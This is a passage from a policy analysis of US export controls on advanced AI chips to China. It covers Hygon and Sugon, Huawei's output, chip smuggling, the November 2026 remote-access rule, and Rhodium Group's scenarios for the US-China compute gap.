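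CXMT has plenty of money to expand. Its revenue was 118.7 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, seven times the figure a year earlier (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). But the boom comes from a worldwide shortage of ordinary memory, which CXMT expected to last through the second half of 2026 (王, 2026, *A股半年报全景扫描 AI如何成为业绩增长核心引擎*). While ordinary memory is this profitable, CXMT has a commercial reason to keep making it rather than switch production lines to a product that is harder to make, unless Beijing presses it to.

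A supply-chain source told 郑 that Huawei would account for most of the Chinese accelerators delivered in 2027 and Alibaba's chip unit for the second-largest share. Hygon is competing with other companies for the rest. It may have an advantage over designers that BIS never listed, because it has had to plan for Chinese production since 2022, while they are only now losing access to foreign foundries. Moving a chip to a Chinese foundry means changing the layout, paying for new masks (the templates for printing the circuit) and waiting months for test runs.

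### Would China have replaced American chips anyway?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls "a failure" in May 2025. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from about 95% to 50% in four years, and that the controls had given Chinese competitors determination and government support. Zhang, writing in the state-owned *Global Times*, also says US controls are speeding up China's drive for self-sufficiency, and cites industry analysts who say geopolitical uncertainty is pushing users towards Chinese chips. Huang and the *Global Times* both have an interest in this conclusion, because Nvidia wants to sell in China and the Chinese government wants the controls to look futile.

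The behavior of private companies lends support to their argument. Chinese internet companies kept buying Nvidia's chips for as long as they could, including the slower versions made for China. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in November 2026 that the company was training its next Qwen model on accelerators from its own chip unit. A brokerage analyst quoted by 郑 expects the new US limits on foreign data centers to shift still more demand to Chinese suppliers. A company that trains its models on Chinese chips also pays for the software and engineering that make those chips easier for others to use.

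Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing had decided to develop its own chips long before the listing. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, the year Hygon was founded, and Hygon licensed AMD's technology in 2016 to build Chinese processors. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) that Washington should keep the controls because Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia. On this view, selling China more American chips would give it more computing power without persuading it to stop developing its own.

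Hygon's history supports this reply better for server processors than for accelerators. The Chinese state was already paying for a domestic server processor when American ones were freely available, and it still prefers Hygon's. US controls did more to change which accelerators private customers bought. Nvidia's best chips had been their first choice, and when they could no longer buy those, a less capable Chinese chip became worth the trouble of adopting.

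However, Chinese designers had more orders in late 2026 than Chinese foundries and memory makers could fill. The controls helped create that demand, but they also kept the designers from using foreign foundries and memory to meet it. Over a year or two, the supply shortage probably matters more than the added demand. Over a longer period, the extra revenue could pay for the factories China now lacks, if Chinese companies can obtain or build the equipment for them.

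## How far do these controls limit the compute for frontier AI?

In July 2026, seven years after BIS listed it, Sugon announced a system with 100,000 AI accelerators that uses Hygon's chips. Chinese developers have probably had several times as much computing power from Nvidia chips rented abroad or smuggled into China, and listing Sugon did not limit either source.

### What Sugon and Hygon supply

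In December 2025, Sugon showed a cluster of 10,000 accelerators in Kunshan, near Shanghai (Pandaily, *Sugon Unveils scaleX 10,000-GPU Supercluster*, 2025). Four months later, it announced 60,000 accelerators in the central Chinese city of Zhengzhou for scientific work such as drug discovery (Ma, *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips*, 2026). The July system, the Sugon 8000, is at the same site, so its 100,000 accelerators probably include the earlier 60,000. Sugon has begun work on a second system of that size with a Beijing research institute.

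These counts come from Sugon. Chen's *国内首个十万卡AI超集群“曙光8000”来了* (2026), which covers the launch, gives no peak speed, so the machine is hard to compare with others. Chen mentions "Hygon and other" Chinese chips, and 快科技's *国家超算互联网核心节点正式上线* (2026) reports that the site can mix accelerators from several brands, so some of the 100,000 accelerators may not be Hygon's.

It is also unclear whether the whole machine can work on one task. Sugon told Chen that more than 70 applications had run on 10,000 accelerators at once, a tenth of the total. An industry speaker quoted in Jiemian's *From chips to systems* (2026) said China could broadly build clusters of about 10,000, but that keeping a network of 100,000 stable would be far harder. A self-published article by 玩机测评局 (2026), *首个全国产10万卡AI超集群“曙光8000”投用，对比英伟达到底差在哪？*, credits the Sugon 8000 with 97.29% effective training time in large runs. That figure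 reflects time lost to faults, so even if it is right, it is weak evidence of speed. The article also concedes that Chinese chips individually trail Nvidia's latest.

Hygon's accounts do not list accelerators separately, so its accelerator shipments and market share are unknown. Zheng's supply-chain source expects it to trail Huawei and Alibaba in 2027.

No leading AI model is publicly known to have been trained on Hygon's accelerators. According to broker research cited by 中财网, Hygon has adapted three prominent Chinese models for these chips: Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Tencent's Hy4. Adapting a model means changing the software so that the finished model runs on a different chip. Training a model takes far more computing power and puts much greater demands on the network between chips.

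Hygon had apparently stopped selling processors to Sugon by 2022, so it is unclear how its chips came to be in a Sugon machine. Another company may own the machine and have bought the accelerators. Or Hygon may consider its newer chips outside US jurisdiction, a position BIS would find hard to challenge if a Chinese foundry makes them.

### Other sources of Chinese compute

Huawei is the largest Chinese supplier of accelerators, and American supporters of export controls think its output is small. In a Hudson Institute analysis, Feith cites an estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025, McGuire assumed that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. He calculated that its output would still fall from 4% to 2% of Nvidia's total computing power, because Nvidia's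 chips are improving faster. Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 560,000 of its Zhenwu M890 chips, according to Sinolytics' *China's AI compute*, which warns against ranking vendors by such counts.

For most of 2026, Chinese companies could also buy some Nvidia chips legally. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but more memory, qualifies. The exporter must show that the sale will not make American customers wait longer and that shipments to China do not exceed half of US shipments. An independent American laboratory must test the chips. The change does not help Sugon, because the exporter must also certify that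 no restriction on the buyer prohibits the sale.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, 2026, then stopped shipping them. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that the company gave no reason and did not say whether it would resume.

Smuggling may have supplied much more. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, relies partly on private data, but public trade statistics lend the estimate some support. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of that gap could be innocent, because China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan counts them by where it shipped them. The stronger evidence is that servers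 reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia average about $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of this suspicious trade in 2026.

Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centers. In October 2026, before BIS restricted this remote access, the Russian technology site ServerNews, citing the *South China Morning Post*, put it at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

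The table roughly converts these estimates into H100 equivalents. The rows for Huawei and the H200 count only chips made or sold in one period, while the other rows count chips in use.

| Source | Rough number of H100s | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Sugon 8000 | At most 100,000 | Each accelerator is no faster than an H100 |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 150,000 to 400,000 | One B300 equals about 2.4 H100s |
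| Licensed H200s, one quarter | 80,000 | $30,000 per chip |
| Smuggled chips | 1.1 million | 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling |
| Chips rented abroad in 2026 | 1 million | As reported |

At $30,000 per chip, the $11 billion of suspicious trade would amount to about 370,000 H100s, a third of the smuggling estimate. The rest of the estimate depends on earlier years and on data that SemiAnalysis has not published. Even if the true total is only about 370,000, it exceeds the most the Sugon 8000 could supply.

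### The remote-access rule

Renting chips was legal because BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore use a chip in Malaysia even if shipping that chip to the company would have required a license. The release of Kimi K3 drew attention to this gap, and by August 2026 a US agency was studying how Chinese developers rented Nvidia chips, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

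The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 still controls the chips, not the rental service. As Morrison Foerster explains, anyone who exports, reexports or transfers an advanced chip now needs a license if they know it will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies that are based in China or whose ultimate parent is based there. Moving a chip later from a permitted use to a prohibited one can also require a license, so an operator cannot avoid the rule simply by signing Chinese tenants after the chips arrive.

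Compute counts as significant above a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000. That is about 760 Nvidia H100s, which have a TPP of about 15,800 each, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each.

A cluster within the threshold can still do useful work. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which are as fast as H100s at arithmetic. The same run would take about five months on 760 H800s. But V3 is two years old, and developers now train much larger models. 郑 found that big Chinese companies were planning or deploying overseas training clusters of nearly 100,000 chips, mostly B200s. A cluster of that size is about 300 times the threshold.

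A developer might try to stay below the threshold by renting 700 H100s in each of many places. BIS anticipated this and counts data centers together if they share work as a unified whole, even if only a network connects them. Data centers with no such link each stay below the threshold, but they are poorly suited to training one large model.

Data centers that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The rule has already disrupted new projects. Nanos and colleagues write that Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and that some operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. They also point out that a Chinese company can still build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad.

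Enforcement depends on sellers knowing who will use the chips. On November 23 the Commerce Department listed Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American AI compute to Chinese customers. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, the listing had been stalled for months despite pressure from the Treasury secretary and others. As with Nettrix, which BIS listed for supporting Sugon, the government was late to restrict the company by name.

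### How large the gap could become

Rhodium Group, a research firm, modeled how US policy could affect the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to computing power available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. In the first scenario, the US government bargains with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big US cloud companies. In the second, it enforces the remote-access rule, suppresses smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses. Rhodium also varied how successfully China expands its own chip production.

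| | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese production expands slowly | 2030, if it expands quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining and supervised renting | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Enforcement matters most in 2027 because China still gets much of its computing power from foreign chips. Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement would double that year's ratio from 6 to 12. By 2030, Chinese factories have had time to grow, and the ratio under strict enforcement is either 17 or 5, depending on their output.

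Assuming, as a simplification, that the American total is the same in both scenarios, strict enforcement leaves China with about 6% as much compute as the US in 2030 if production expands slowly and 20% if it expands quickly. Under the bargaining policy, the figures are 20% and 33%. Faster production adds 13 or 14 percentage points under either policy, but this more than triples China's compute under strict enforcement, when foreign chips are scarce, and increases it by only two-thirds under the bargaining policy.

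The table also shows why the argument about self-sufficiency matters. If strict enforcement causes Chinese production to expand quickly, the United States would end 2030 with a ratio of 5 to 1, the same as under bargaining with slow expansion, though with a much larger lead in the years before then. If Chinese production would expand at the same rate under either policy, strict enforcement leaves a wider gap throughout. We cannot tell from Hygon's history which case is closer to the truth.

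Rhodium thinks a muddled outcome between the two scenarios is more likely than either one. Its ratios compare national totals of compute, and US companies divide their share among many competing developers and paying users. China could narrow the gap at the frontier by concentrating its chips on one or two developers, so a 12-to-1 US lead in total compute does not necessarily mean that the largest American training run is 12 times the size of the largest Chinese one.

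### Slowing down safely, or giving up leverage

Some supporters of strict controls want a US lead in AI so that American developers can slow down. They worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI, and especially about the point when models could build their successors without human help. They reason that if this kind of AI is dangerous enough to justify slowing development, American developers can accept limits only if Chinese developers are slowed too. Restricting compute would slow Chinese developers without Beijing's agreement. Rhodium Group associates this argument with the AI developer Anthropic and others who favor tight controls.

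The argument holds only if the danger is serious, a shortage of compute is what holds Chinese developers back, and the controls last as long as the slowdown. American developers must also use their lead to slow down. A larger lead over Chinese rivals does not ease competition among American companies, so the argument also requires an agreement or a law that binds them.

Sugon's late exascale machine suggests that losing American suppliers can delay a company by years, which might be enough for a short slowdown. Its 100,000-accelerator system suggests that a listing will not hold a company back indefinitely. But the listing covered only some organizations, so Sugon's recovery is weak evidence about what controls on every source of compute would achieve. It also doesn't help assess the claims about danger or about what American developers would do.

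Jensen Huang of Nvidia leads the opposition to tighter controls. Rhodium reports that he and his allies regard self-improvement as another step in ordinary AI development, and argue that tighter controls would speed up Chinese independence and waste a chance to keep China reliant on American compute. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes Huang as saying in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, allows that limited sales could in theory deny revenue to Huawei and other Chinese designers, but warns that they would erode America's main advantage, its lead in compute.

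*US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) quotes one Chinese analyst who thinks a long halt in H200 sales could speed up the move to Chinese chips, and another who expects the gap between the best American and Chinese models to "persist for quite some time". The second view is a more notable admission because the article appeared in the state-owned *Global Times*.

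The AMD partnership supports Huang's premise that dependence creates leverage, but it also shows that using that leverage can end the dependence, since Hygon carried on without AMD. The partnership is a poor guide to the effects of selling H200s, however, because a buyer of finished chips gets computing power but no rights to the design.

Huang's argument also holds only if Chinese customers remain dependent, and Beijing is trying to prevent that by steering them to Chinese chips. Even if they kept buying from Nvidia, an H200 already in a Chinese data center would keep working after Washington stopped sales. Renting through American cloud companies, as in Rhodium's first scenario, would give Washington more control, because the provider could cut off access at any time. But a developer that had already trained and downloaded a model would still have it.
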